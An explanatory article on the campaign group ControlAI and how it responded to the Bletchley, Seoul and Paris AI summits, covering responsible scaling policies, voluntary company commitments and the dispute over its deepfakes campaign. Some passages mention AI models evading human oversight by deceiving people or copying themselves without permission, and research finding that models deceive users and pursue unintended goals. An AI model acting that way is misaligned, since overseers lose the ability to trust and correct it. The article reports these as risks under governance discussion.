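# ControlAI's responses to the Seoul and Paris AI summits

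## ControlAI and the first AI safety summit, 2023

ControlAI is a non-profit campaign group in London that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Andrea Miotti founded it in October 2023, a few weeks before the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. By then ControlAI had settled views on what an AI summit should deliver, many of them formed in the weeks before Bletchley.

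According to its *About Us* page, ControlAI is a private company limited by guarantee in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a tax category for non-profits that campaign on policy. Its early ties were to Conjecture, a London AI start-up. Miotti signed ControlAI's main paper for the summit as a member of both organisations, but signed a draft treaty as a member of Conjecture alone. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), as the draft is titled, would ban developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computing power.

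The summit paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), asked governments to cap AI training at 10^24 floating-point operations (the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model), which Miotti put at around the size of ChatGPT. Only one institution in the world, a consortium under international control, could exceed the cap. Companies working below it but above a lower "danger threshold" would first have to give a regulator positive evidence that their system was safe. Miotti and Akash Wasil, who also worked at ControlAI, had both signed an earlier version of the paper. The proposals were meant to prevent extinction, a risk Miotti argued came from "scaling", the building of ever larger, more autonomous and more opaque systems. He argued that most useful AI research did not need scaling. ControlAI has since turned to national law as well, and more than 100 British parliamentarians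 support its *Campaign Statement*, which calls for binding regulation.

### What a summit can produce

An AI summit is a meeting of governments to which the host also invites companies, academics and campaign groups. About 150 people attended the Bletchley summit. They represented 28 countries, including China and the United States, as well as the European Union, the large AI developers and civil society.

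The countries agreed on a joint declaration on the first day. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and ten AI companies and divisions agreed on a plan for testing new models before and after release. The summit also launched a scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Britain opened an AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests models, at the same time. Later summits have built on this work.

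None of this is legally binding. The Declaration is not a treaty, and it created no body that could penalise a country or a company for ignoring it. In the testing plan, which the UK Government published as *Safety Testing* (2023), governments "plan" to invest in testing and the participants express a "shared ambition" to put the results into practice. Accounts from the time sometimes overstated what had been agreed. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) called the summit a major diplomatic achievement and wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed the commitment on testing. Those four joined the Declaration, but they are not among the ten countries that the testing plan names alongside the European Union. Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, disclosed that his staff had helped to shape the summit.

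Rishi Sunak, the British Prime Minister, defended the voluntary approach, telling reporters that "Legislation takes time, and we need to move faster," according to DatacenterDynamics' *AI Safety Institute will work with others round the world, says Sunak*. The Labour opposition wanted binding rules. But Sunak also said at the closing press conference that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023).

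### Responsible scaling policies and the case against them

ControlAI aimed its campaign at responsible scaling policies, a company's own rules for which safeguards it must have before it builds or releases more capable models. ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out the general scheme in September 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the group asked companies to specify in advance which abilities would make further scaling unsafe, how to test for them, what protections each would require, and whether the company would pause if the protections were not ready. It also wanted outsiders to be able to check.

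Anthropic had adopted such a policy a week earlier. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels and placed its own Claude 2 at level 2. One way for a model to reach level 3 was through a test of autonomy, in which testers set it tasks covering the basic skills it would need to gather resources and survive in the real world without human help. An overall success rate of 50% put the model at level 3. Anthropic then had to stop training until its security was good enough that criminals, terrorists and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anthropic promised to repeat its tests each time the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold, and to set the trigger short of the level that worried it, with a margin of about sixfold.

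Miotti's first objection concerned the burden of proof. Under a scaling policy, the company may go on training until a test shows danger, whereas in nuclear power, he argued, the operator has to show safety first. Waiting for evidence of danger makes little sense if the danger is extinction. Anthropic's margin partly answers this objection, because the tests should give early warning. But that depends on how good the tests are, and Anthropic wrote that it did not expect them to be comprehensive. Miotti admitted that his alternative was difficult too, because experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". A law that demanded such proof in 2023 would in practice have stopped the training of every model above the danger threshold, at least for a while, though ControlAI would probably not have objected to that.

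His point about enforcement was well supported. Nobody outside Anthropic could penalise the company for breaking its policy. Anthropic could also loosen its restrictions after consulting governments in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. METR recommended a similar clause. Anthropic had not yet worked out what protections the safety levels above 3 would need, and described the approach as "building the airplane while flying it". The company could rewrite the rules with its board's approval, and it has done so repeatedly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, and its notes on the safety levels, which organised the whole of the first version, are in an appendix.

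Other charges fit less well. Miotti wrote that scaling policies did not oblige a company to say whether it would pause after finding a dangerous ability. METR's scheme called for companies to say this, and Anthropic had committed to pausing and described the steps. In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, ControlAI later summarised the dispute and made the stronger claim that the policies would have let companies scale "without limits or guardrails". The policies did contain limits, but each company wrote its own and could change them, which would have been a better objection. In the same summary, ControlAI said that all the major AI companies had admitted that advanced AI has a 10 to 25% chance of wiping out humanity. *Taking control* attributes that figure only to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and there it refers to a catastrophe on the scale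 of civilisation.

METR, which had helped design the policies, wrote that it expected voluntary rules to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It revised that paragraph on 26 October after readers worried that it might seem to think otherwise. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had supplied much of the thinking behind the policies, agreed. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023), he argued that even early policies such as Anthropic's reduced risk, because they made protective measures urgent and a pause more likely if those measures fell behind, and that very good policies might cut the risk tenfold. One reader called that figure "wild", since he expected such policies to buy a pause of a few years at most. Christiano replied that he was assuming international regulation as well, and that a pause could last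 much longer if the safety problem turned out to be very hard. He also accepted that a global, properly enforced pause would reduce risk more than scaling policies could.

The two sides were closer on substance than the campaign made it look. Christiano thought clear warning signs would probably arrive before a catastrophe, while Miotti was unwilling to rely on that. They also differed about the politics of company policies. METR saw these policies as practice for later law, which both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry could support. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies competed on safety, and it welcomed the British government's support for the idea in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the summit. The other side worried that official approval would sound like permission. A commenter under Christiano's post feared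 that the public would take the phrase "responsible scaling" to mean that pushing ahead was as safe as could be. In October 2023, nobody had much evidence about which effect would be stronger.

### The campaign and what it can claim

ControlAI's website dates the campaign to November and December 2023, but most of the visible activity came in the second half of October, before the summit opened. The group commissioned a YouGov poll of British voters on 18 and 19 October, and ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reported 78% support for a global AI watchdog and 60% for a treaty banning "smarter-than-human" AI. Miotti's paper cited the poll a little imprecisely, giving 74% as the share who wanted government to prevent AI from reaching superhuman capabilities. In ControlAI's write-up, 74% wanted to prevent AI from reaching them *rapidly*, and 60%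 wanted to prevent it outright.

ControlAI claims four achievements: it made AI a front-page subject in Britain, reversed an endorsement of scaling policies, kept both scaling and scaling policies out of the summit's communiqué, and saw the Prime Minister use a speech to recognise AI as a major extinction risk.

The claim about the communiqué accurately describes its text. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) does not contain the word "scaling". In it, the governments asked developers for safety testing, evaluations, and transparency about "their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities". A company with a scaling policy could reasonably answer that it had just published such a plan, but the Declaration contains neither the thresholds nor the promise to pause that distinguish a scaling policy.

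The claim of a reversal is much harder to accept, because the British government went on promoting the idea at the summit. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired a session on "Responsible Capability Scaling". In her summary, published in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), she credited companies with "significant progress" on safety policies, including scaling policies, and wanted better ones within months. She also called company policies "just the baseline" and not a replacement for regulation, which is close to what both METR and ControlAI had been saying. Seven companies had published safety policies on 27 October, and a minister later told the UK Parliament that the government had encouraged them to. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read writer on AI who shares much of ControlAI's fear of extinction, regretted in *On the UK Summit* (2023) that the Declaration neglected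 existential risk. But he called the published policies "an excellent development" and thought they were one of the best things about the summit.

Sunak did not use the term "responsible scaling" in his main speech before the summit or in his closing statement (Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). ControlAI adds that he refused to use it "when expressly asked", but gives no date, questioner or transcript. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted the statement by AI experts that mitigating the risk of extinction should be a global priority. But he went on to say that people need not lose sleep over it, that some experts thought it would never happen, and that Britain would not "rush to regulate". Taken together, these remarks fall short of recognising a major risk. The experts had also issued their statement months before ControlAI existed.

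The press claim is partly plausible. ControlAI lists eight items from 20 to 30 October, in papers from the *Guardian* to the *Daily Star*, including an article by Miotti in the *Daily Mail*. The list does not show which items made the front page, and a summit hosted by the Prime Minister would have drawn reporters anyway.

Even if the Declaration suited ControlAI, the public evidence shows only that the group's campaign may have influenced it. ControlAI cites no earlier draft that endorsed scaling policies and no official who says that the campaign had such a passage removed. Other groups were campaigning too. PauseAI, a protest group, demonstrated at Bletchley, and another group put up billboards in London asking for a pause on scaling, though *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) described ControlAI's campaign as the bigger one. Jack Stilgoe, an academic who studies the governance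 of technology, attacked "responsible capability scaling" in the week of the summit for his own reasons, writing in *Figuring on Biggering* that such proposals could not be trusted to give an honest assessment of AI risk. The Declaration also had to be acceptable to 28 countries, which could alone explain why it didn't mention a new and contested company policy.

The summit can also be judged on the scale that Miotti published beforehand. An "adequate" result required all participants to acknowledge that continued frontier AI development (work on the most capable general-purpose models) posed an extinction risk. They also had to agree in principle to limit scaling, require proof of safety before development or deployment, and work towards an international regime. An "excellent" result required concrete limits and a commitment to end the race. The Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic,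 harm" but contains no limits. On Miotti's scale, the outcome was nearer to "insufficient", although the plan for government testing meant that companies would no longer be the only judges of their models.

Some of what Miotti wanted came up in the discussions. One session considered restricting frontier development, with "potentially even a pause" in some aspects of it. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) notes a suggestion that governments might in certain circumstances presume models dangerous until proven safe. Several participants expected that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. The participants left these questions to the next summits. Miotti's timetable called for the second summit to consider a treaty six months after Bletchley. That summit met on time, in Seoul, and produced another set of voluntary company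 promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

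## The Seoul summit and its voluntary company commitments, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Most were American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, but Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China also signed. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, the commitments drew on the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. They therefore resembled the responsible scaling policies that ControlAI had campaigned against before the Bletchley summit.

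### What the companies promised

AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the eight numbered paragraphs of the commitments in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Companies first promise to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They should consider what a model can do, where people will use it, how well the safeguards work and, where appropriate, the results of outside tests.

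The company then sets thresholds, the points at which a severe risk "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It can define a threshold by a model's abilities, by an estimate of the risk or in other ways, as long as someone can tell whether a model has crossed it. It also has to explain how it chose its thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations and monitor how close its models are to crossing a threshold. The company makes the final decision on thresholds, though it is supposed to consult governments and other trusted outsiders.

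Next, the company describes how it will keep risks below the thresholds, such as by changing a model's behaviour or protecting unreleased weights from theft. If a model reaches a threshold, the company may keep developing or deploying it only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", where no safeguards could achieve this, it promises not to develop or deploy the model.

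The remaining paragraphs cover investment in safety, internal responsibilities and openness. Companies may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the public benefit justifies. They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to check their work, so a company with no outside checks could comply by saying so. Each signatory had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France.

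The commitments partly met Miotti's objections of 2023. He had complained that scaling policies did not oblige a company to say whether it would stop, and here sixteen organisations promised to. A company whose model had reached a threshold also had to satisfy itself about safety before going further, which moved a little of the burden of proof onto the developer. But the company had nothing to prove below the threshold, and it both set the threshold and judged whether a model had reached it. Nobody could penalise a company that broke its commitments. The signatories could also change their approach if they explained the change publicly. On a literal reading, a company could raise a threshold that its next model was about to reach and still comply.

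### What the governments promised

Governments agreed on three texts, collected in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, in which they only "note" the company commitments. They attached a statement of intent on cooperation between AI safety institutes. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, counted the spread of these institutes among the summit's substantive results, because Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced their own.

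The third text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, matters most for ControlAI's later criticism of Paris. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to "identify thresholds" at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit. Their two main examples of severe risk were that a model could help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and that it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The second is close to the loss of control that worries ControlAI, though the ministers did not mention extinction or superintelligence.

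The British government presented this as a firmer agreement than it was. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, its press release from the end of the summit, said that countries had agreed for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers had expressed a plan and an ambition, but they gave nobody the job of drafting the proposals and did not say what should happen to a model that crossed a shared threshold.

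In the same press release, Michelle Donelan, still Britain's technology secretary, said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work together to determine where risks became severe. If governments had done their part, companies would no longer have been the only ones setting thresholds, which would have answered some of ControlAI's case against scaling policies. But the Paris statement contained no thresholds. China took part in the Seoul discussions but did not sign the ministers' statement, so even if the proposals had succeeded, they would have started without one of the two leading AI powers.

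### ControlAI's judgement of Seoul

No known statement by ControlAI dates from the week of the Seoul summit. The media page on its website lists nothing between 17 May and 24 July 2024. The item for 17 May is an article in *The Times* headlined "Humanity has no strong protection against AI, experts warn", but ControlAI's connection to it is unclear from the list. Other campaigners did comment. In *Statement in the run-up to the Seoul AI Safety Summit*, Bello (2024) made recommendations on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, chiefly that someone coordinate the work of the safety institutes. ControlAI may have commented on social media or in private, and the lack of a known statement is not evidence that it approved or disapproved of the outcome.

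The group's known verdict came almost nine months later, in early February 2025, when the news site Transformer obtained a draft of the Paris statement and asked experts about it. In Transformer's *Leaked*, Miotti called the draft "a wasted opportunity to build upon the historic progress" of the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

This praise is surprising because in 2023 ControlAI had listed among its achievements keeping scaling policies out of the Bletchley communiqué. Six months after Bletchley, the Seoul summit's best-known product was an international set of promises built on the same idea. There was also no sign of the treaty Miotti had wanted.

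ControlAI is unlikely to have changed its mind about company policies, because in January 2025 it had published a collection of promises that it accused AI companies of breaking. Miotti may have had the governments in mind. At Bletchley they had acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm, and at Seoul they had promised to work on common limits. He could consistently welcome that while thinking little of what the companies had signed. He was also criticising a draft that barely mentioned risk, which gave him an obvious reason to speak well of its predecessors. These two explanations are compatible, and both are more plausible than a change of mind. But the only evidence is half a sentence to a reporter, in which Miotti did not say what the progress consisted of, so it would be a mistake to read it as an endorsement of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

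### The deepfakes campaign

At the time of the summit, ControlAI's main public campaign was for a ban on deepfakes and had little to do with summits or superintelligence. The campaign ran from December 2023 to June 2024, according to ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes*. The group defined deepfakes as AI-generated voices, images or videos, made without consent, that a reasonable person would mistake for real.

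ControlAI argued that existing law slowed the sharing of sexual deepfakes but did not cover the people who made them possible. It wanted legal liability along the whole supply chain, including those who produce the technology, those who create or enable the content and those who help spread it. It offered British MPs a draft amendment to attach to an existing bill, which it considered the fastest route, and a full bill written with the help of parliamentary lawyers. It also drafted a US bill.

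ControlAI counts 64 British legislators who publicly backed the policy, from both Houses of Parliament and the devolved legislatures. They included Labour's John McDonnell and Jess Phillips and the Conservatives Miriam Cates and Sir Robert Buckland. A motion in the Scottish Parliament supported ControlAI by name. That is a respectable result for an organisation a few months old, although politicians risked very little by backing a campaign against fake pornography and fraud.

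The campaign later became something of an embarrassment. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's current plan for lobbying legislators, accused much of the AI safety field of avoiding the subject of extinction when talking to politicians. He also criticized the group's own early work, writing that it had begun with short campaigns, including the one on deepfakes, "to get things going funding-wise".

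In comments on Alfour's post on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk, several readers questioned the honesty of ControlAI's deepfakes campaign. A critic named David said he was glad that ControlAI had stopped focusing on deepfakes, because campaigns on current issues often led to dishonest scaremongering. Alfour replied that he did not think the campaign had been misleading. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He wrote that the campaign greatly exaggerated the problem of deepfakes, used "extremely cherry-picked statistics" and offered no real arguments. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith, using deepfakes to slow down AI.

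In one reply, Alfour defended the campaign page by spelling out its reasoning that deepfakes make identity theft and non-consensual pornography far easier, and that anyone can make them from a single photo or a ten-second voice clip. He added that the detailed arguments were in a separate policy report. He asked Habryka how serious he thought ControlAI had made deepfakes out to be, and invited him to make his case that regulating AI on these grounds would do more harm than good.

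Alfour made the stronger case about the page's content, since it did contain arguments and Habryka named none of the statistics he objected to. Habryka had better grounds for his suspicion about motive. A group founded to prevent extinction spent half a year on a different harm, and its proposal would have made AI developers liable for what their technology produced. Alfour did not say in the exchange whether slowing AI was part of the purpose. But campaigners often support a policy for more than one reason, and someone who wants to slow AI can also sincerely want to stop fake pornography.

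In another LessWrong discussion in 2026, a commenter accused ControlAI's leaders of consistent deception and "strategic conflation" involving existential risk. Miotti answered that the group had spoken openly about extinction for years, mentioned it on its homepage and had more than 130 legislators supporting campaigns that named it. He asked for specific examples and sources, and complained that Habryka had been making vague accusations for years. Miotti's examples of openness are real, but none of the dated ones falls between October 2023 and October 2024, a period that includes the whole deepfakes campaign. "Conflation" is still the wrong word for that campaign, because its public statement concerned sexual imagery, fraud and damage to democracy and did not mention extinction.

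ControlAI has since adopted a rule that would exclude such a campaign. In its April 2026 fundraising post, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, the group wrote that it communicates only about extinction risk from superintelligence. It argued that vague public dislike of AI was not enough and was sometimes harmful, because it would lead to weak policies that did not stop superintelligence.

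### How far the companies have kept their promises

The companies' frameworks were due when the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Nine days later, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, announced that most of the original sixteen signatories had fallen short on at least one part of the promise. It named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among them, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

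More organisations had joined by then, and the UK government updated its list three days before the summit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) put the total at twenty and found that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had no published framework in November 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update that month, counted at least twelve companies worldwide that had published or announced one; more than half of them had done so during 2025. The Seoul commitments probably contributed to this by setting a deadline.

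In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. More seriously, they found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word. Meta, for example, promised security for its most dangerous models only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Google warned that it might not adopt its own protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones, though the Seoul text contains neither exception.

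The promise to stop has fared worst. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI and Mistral, both Seoul signatories, and to DeepSeek, which had not signed. Anthropic came first with a C+. The index covers much more than the Seoul commitments, and its publisher is a campaign group. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. A company that does this openly and explains why may still comply with the letter of the Seoul text, but it has given up much of what made the text worth signing.

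This supports the point ControlAI made about enforcement in 2023. Gallagher argued in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that competition makes such retreats predictable, since any company that pauses loses ground to those that do not. There is also some support for METR's hope that company policies would be practice for later law, since Stelling and colleagues noted that new legislation was building the frameworks into reporting requirements. But such laws can enforce less when the frameworks are vague.

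ControlAI published *Artificial Guarantees*, a collection of evidence against AI companies' promises, in January 2025, a month before the Seoul deadline. It pairs what the companies and their leaders said with what they did, but does not mention the Seoul commitments. One entry contrasts Anthropic's reported pledge not to advance the state of the art with its announcement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "raises the industry bar for intelligence". Another contrasts OpenAI's argument that being a non-profit kept it accountable to humanity with Sam Altman telling shareholders that the company might become a for-profit corporation.

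Those two contrasts are fairly sharp, but others are weaker. ControlAI treats Anthropic's lobbying against testing and auditing rules in California as inconsistent with its call for governments to create testing regimes, but a company can want regulation and still object to a particular bill. It also includes Altman's shift from warning of "lights out for all of us" to predicting that advanced AI would change the world less than people think, though this broke no promise. The companies' later retreat from their pause commitments would have been a stronger example than most of these.

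## The Paris summit and ControlAI's criticism of its statement, February 2025

France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, compared with about 150 people at Bletchley. The agenda was also wider. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) lists five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was now one topic among several, and the agenda did not mention the possibility that an AI system could escape human control.

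Investment drew much of the attention at the summit. The day before the opening, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. European companies and investors then pledged €150 billion, and the European Commission added €50 billion. Even *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a worried commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, called the summit a "successful fundraiser".

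Discussion of extreme risks continued on the margins of the summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher who attended, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that organisations had hastily arranged sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris. The International AI Safety Report, which had grown out of the Bletchley summit and had just appeared in its first full edition, was given a back room. The organisers still promised, in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, to build trusted AI "following on from the Bletchley Park and Seoul Summits".

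### Why France changed the subject

France had signed the Bletchley Declaration while playing down the dangers it described. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, explained this by pointing to a report by a government-appointed AI commission, which largely dismissed the risks of frontier AI as hype. Anne Bouverot, who led the commission's work, later organised the summit.

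The commission suspected that talk of risk served American companies, because safety rules would make it harder for newcomers to enter the market. It cited a US order requiring American providers of computing power to report when foreigners trained powerful models. The commission saw this as a way to slow foreign AI, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American dominance. Pouget pointed out that Washington had imposed reporting requirements on its own AI companies too.

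Macron wanted a European "third way" between the United States and China, and hoped that openness, including AI models that others could freely build on, would help provide it. France also had an interest in helping Mistral, a Paris start-up that built its strategy around open models. The French government had nearly derailed the EU's AI Act while trying to weaken its rules for powerful systems. Pouget thought the French message could appeal to the many countries whose main worry about AI was missing out on it, but he warned that France would have to show it was not simply protecting its own would-be national champions.

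The suspicion about big companies was somewhat justified for voluntary schemes that those companies had designed themselves. It applies poorly to ControlAI, because the cap on training that Miotti proposed in 2023 would have restricted the leading American companies first.

### The leaked draft

In the week before the summit, Transformer published a 30 January draft of the Paris statement, obtained from several sources. Miotti called the draft a wasted opportunity and "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". He also complained that it said "absolutely nothing about the global security risks posed by superintelligent AI systems", while the heads of the top AI companies were rushing to build a technology that they admitted could "end all life on Earth".

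His criticism applies equally to the final version, because the governments hardly changed the text. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada fills in the number of countries, which the draft had left blank, and spells out an abbreviation. It still has a misprint in the passage on jobs ("though" for "through"). ControlAI and the other critics failed to embarrass the organisers into adding something about risk, though they had several days to do so.

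### Testing the charges

If "AI risk" has its ordinary meaning, the charge that the text contained no action on it is too strong. The signatories announced a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support and connect projects in areas such as data, computing power, talent and audits. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and called for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They also wanted to avoid market concentration and promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", the only place in the text where the word "risk" appears. Nick Moës, who ran the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, told Transformer that the energy observatory was an "important step forward" and the platform "promising".

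Most of this was modest even judged by its own goals. An observatory can measure job losses but does not prevent them, and CSIS found no substantial commitments on the environment.

Miotti was right with respect to the risks that ControlAI cares about. The governments promised no testing of models and no research into controlling them, and did not mention weapons. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, made the same complaint about the draft. The signatories said that an "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive approach" would enable AI to be safe, but did not say how. Carroll (2025) reports in *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement* that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who was in Paris, called this "completely meaningless".

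Miotti was also correct that the Paris statement did not mention superintelligence, but the Bletchley and Seoul texts had not used the word either. The Paris statement dropped the more cautious language that governments had used for related dangers. At Bletchley they had warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do not do what people want.

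| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severe dangers named** | Deliberate misuse; loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; models evading human oversight | None |
| **Risk thresholds** | None | Ministers hoped to have proposals ready before Paris | None |
| **Main measures** | Plan for government testing; scientific report | Company safety frameworks; cooperation between safety institutes | Public-interest AI platform; observatories on energy and jobs |

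The missing thresholds are the best evidence that the summit was a "wasted opportunity". Ministers had said they would propose thresholds at the French summit, but the Paris statement contains no proposals and sets no new date for them. In the statement, governments commend the two earlier summits as "essential" to cooperation on safety and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. Leaders at Seoul had used the same verb, so the Paris wording was no less supportive of the companies' commitments, although an article on eTrade for all, the site of a UN-led partnership on digital trade, treated it as a snub just short of ignoring them.

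The summit did lead to some action on risk, though none of it was in the statement. Because the Seoul signatories had to publish their safety frameworks by the summit, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all produced one around that time, though xAI's was still marked as a draft. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Zvi Mowshowitz considered such frameworks the likely concrete legacy of the whole series of summits, even though he thought the Paris statement was "actively worse than nothing".

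Miotti's remark about the companies was a little overstated. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but it was about the extinction of humanity, not of all life on Earth.

### The case for Paris

Bouverot gave the bluntest defence of leaving extreme risks out. Transformer reported that she had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". She was more careful in an interview before the summit, saying of AI escaping human control that there was "no evidence of that risk today" and describing the period around Bletchley as "a bit of a science fiction moment".

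Some relevant evidence existed by then. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed to his company's finding that models can deceive their users and pursue unintended goals even after seemingly innocuous training. That does not amount to a model escaping control, so the word "today" makes Bouverot's claim easier to defend. But the governments at Bletchley and Seoul had been preparing for future models, so the absence of a disaster in early 2025 was a poor reason to stop.

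Others defended the new agenda on its merits. The article on eTrade for all called Paris a success because it moved the debate from "speculative long-term risks" to jobs, market power and the public good, and gave the United Nations a larger role. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* welcomed the shift from talk of existential threats to human rights, sustainability and the future of work, though it still considered the summit a missed opportunity. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, saw the summit's lasting achievement as the chance to marginalise "so-called existential risks" for good.

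These arguments defend the summit's agenda better than its statement. Bletchley had been narrow, and most of the world had good reason to want to discuss access and employment. But governments could have discussed those issues without abandoning their work on thresholds, and the statement had little on present harms either. Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of those harms muted in Paris too.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought it would be a mistake to steer the next summit, in India, back towards Bletchley's goals, which complicates the case for building on the earlier summits, as Miotti had wanted Paris to do. He thought that combining extreme risks with growth and inclusion would weaken the results on all of them, and he preferred a separate process for the countries with the most advanced AI. On that view, a statement for 60 signatories was the wrong place for thresholds. But the summits had been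 the closest thing to such a process, and France had changed their purpose without providing a replacement.

### Who signed and who refused

The Canadian Prime Minister's copy of the statement lists 58 countries, including China and India, as well as the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS counted 61 signatories in all. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the Canadian list, but their absence alone does not show that they refused.

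The American reasons for not signing the statement are known mostly from press reports and inference. According to CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and that the future of AI "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also warned, much as the French commission had, that large companies might ask for safety rules to protect their own position.

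*The Times* reported that the United States had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The text gives little support to some safety advocates' conclusion that Washington dictated the omission of extreme risks. It refers to the UN several times and has a passage on energy and the environment, so the Americans did not get most of what they reportedly wanted. Existential risk was already absent from the text on 30 January, ten days after Donald Trump took office. The French organisers probably needed no American pressure to leave it out, given their own views.

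Britain's official reason for not signing was nearly the opposite of Vance's. A government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Twycross (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, repeated this in July and wrote that Britain had agreed with much of the declaration and had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. She added that the government still intended to introduce AI legislation.

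Speculation about another motive began immediately. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), in *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, reported suggestions that Britain had mainly wanted to side with the United States, while the minister responsible for AI insisted that there were simply parts Britain "didn't quite agree with". Bradley had already argued a week earlier that Britain should strongly consider declining if the Americans did. The government may well have had both reasons. The text was vague, but governments often sign vague texts, and Britain had promoted AI safety at two summits without insisting on precise wording.

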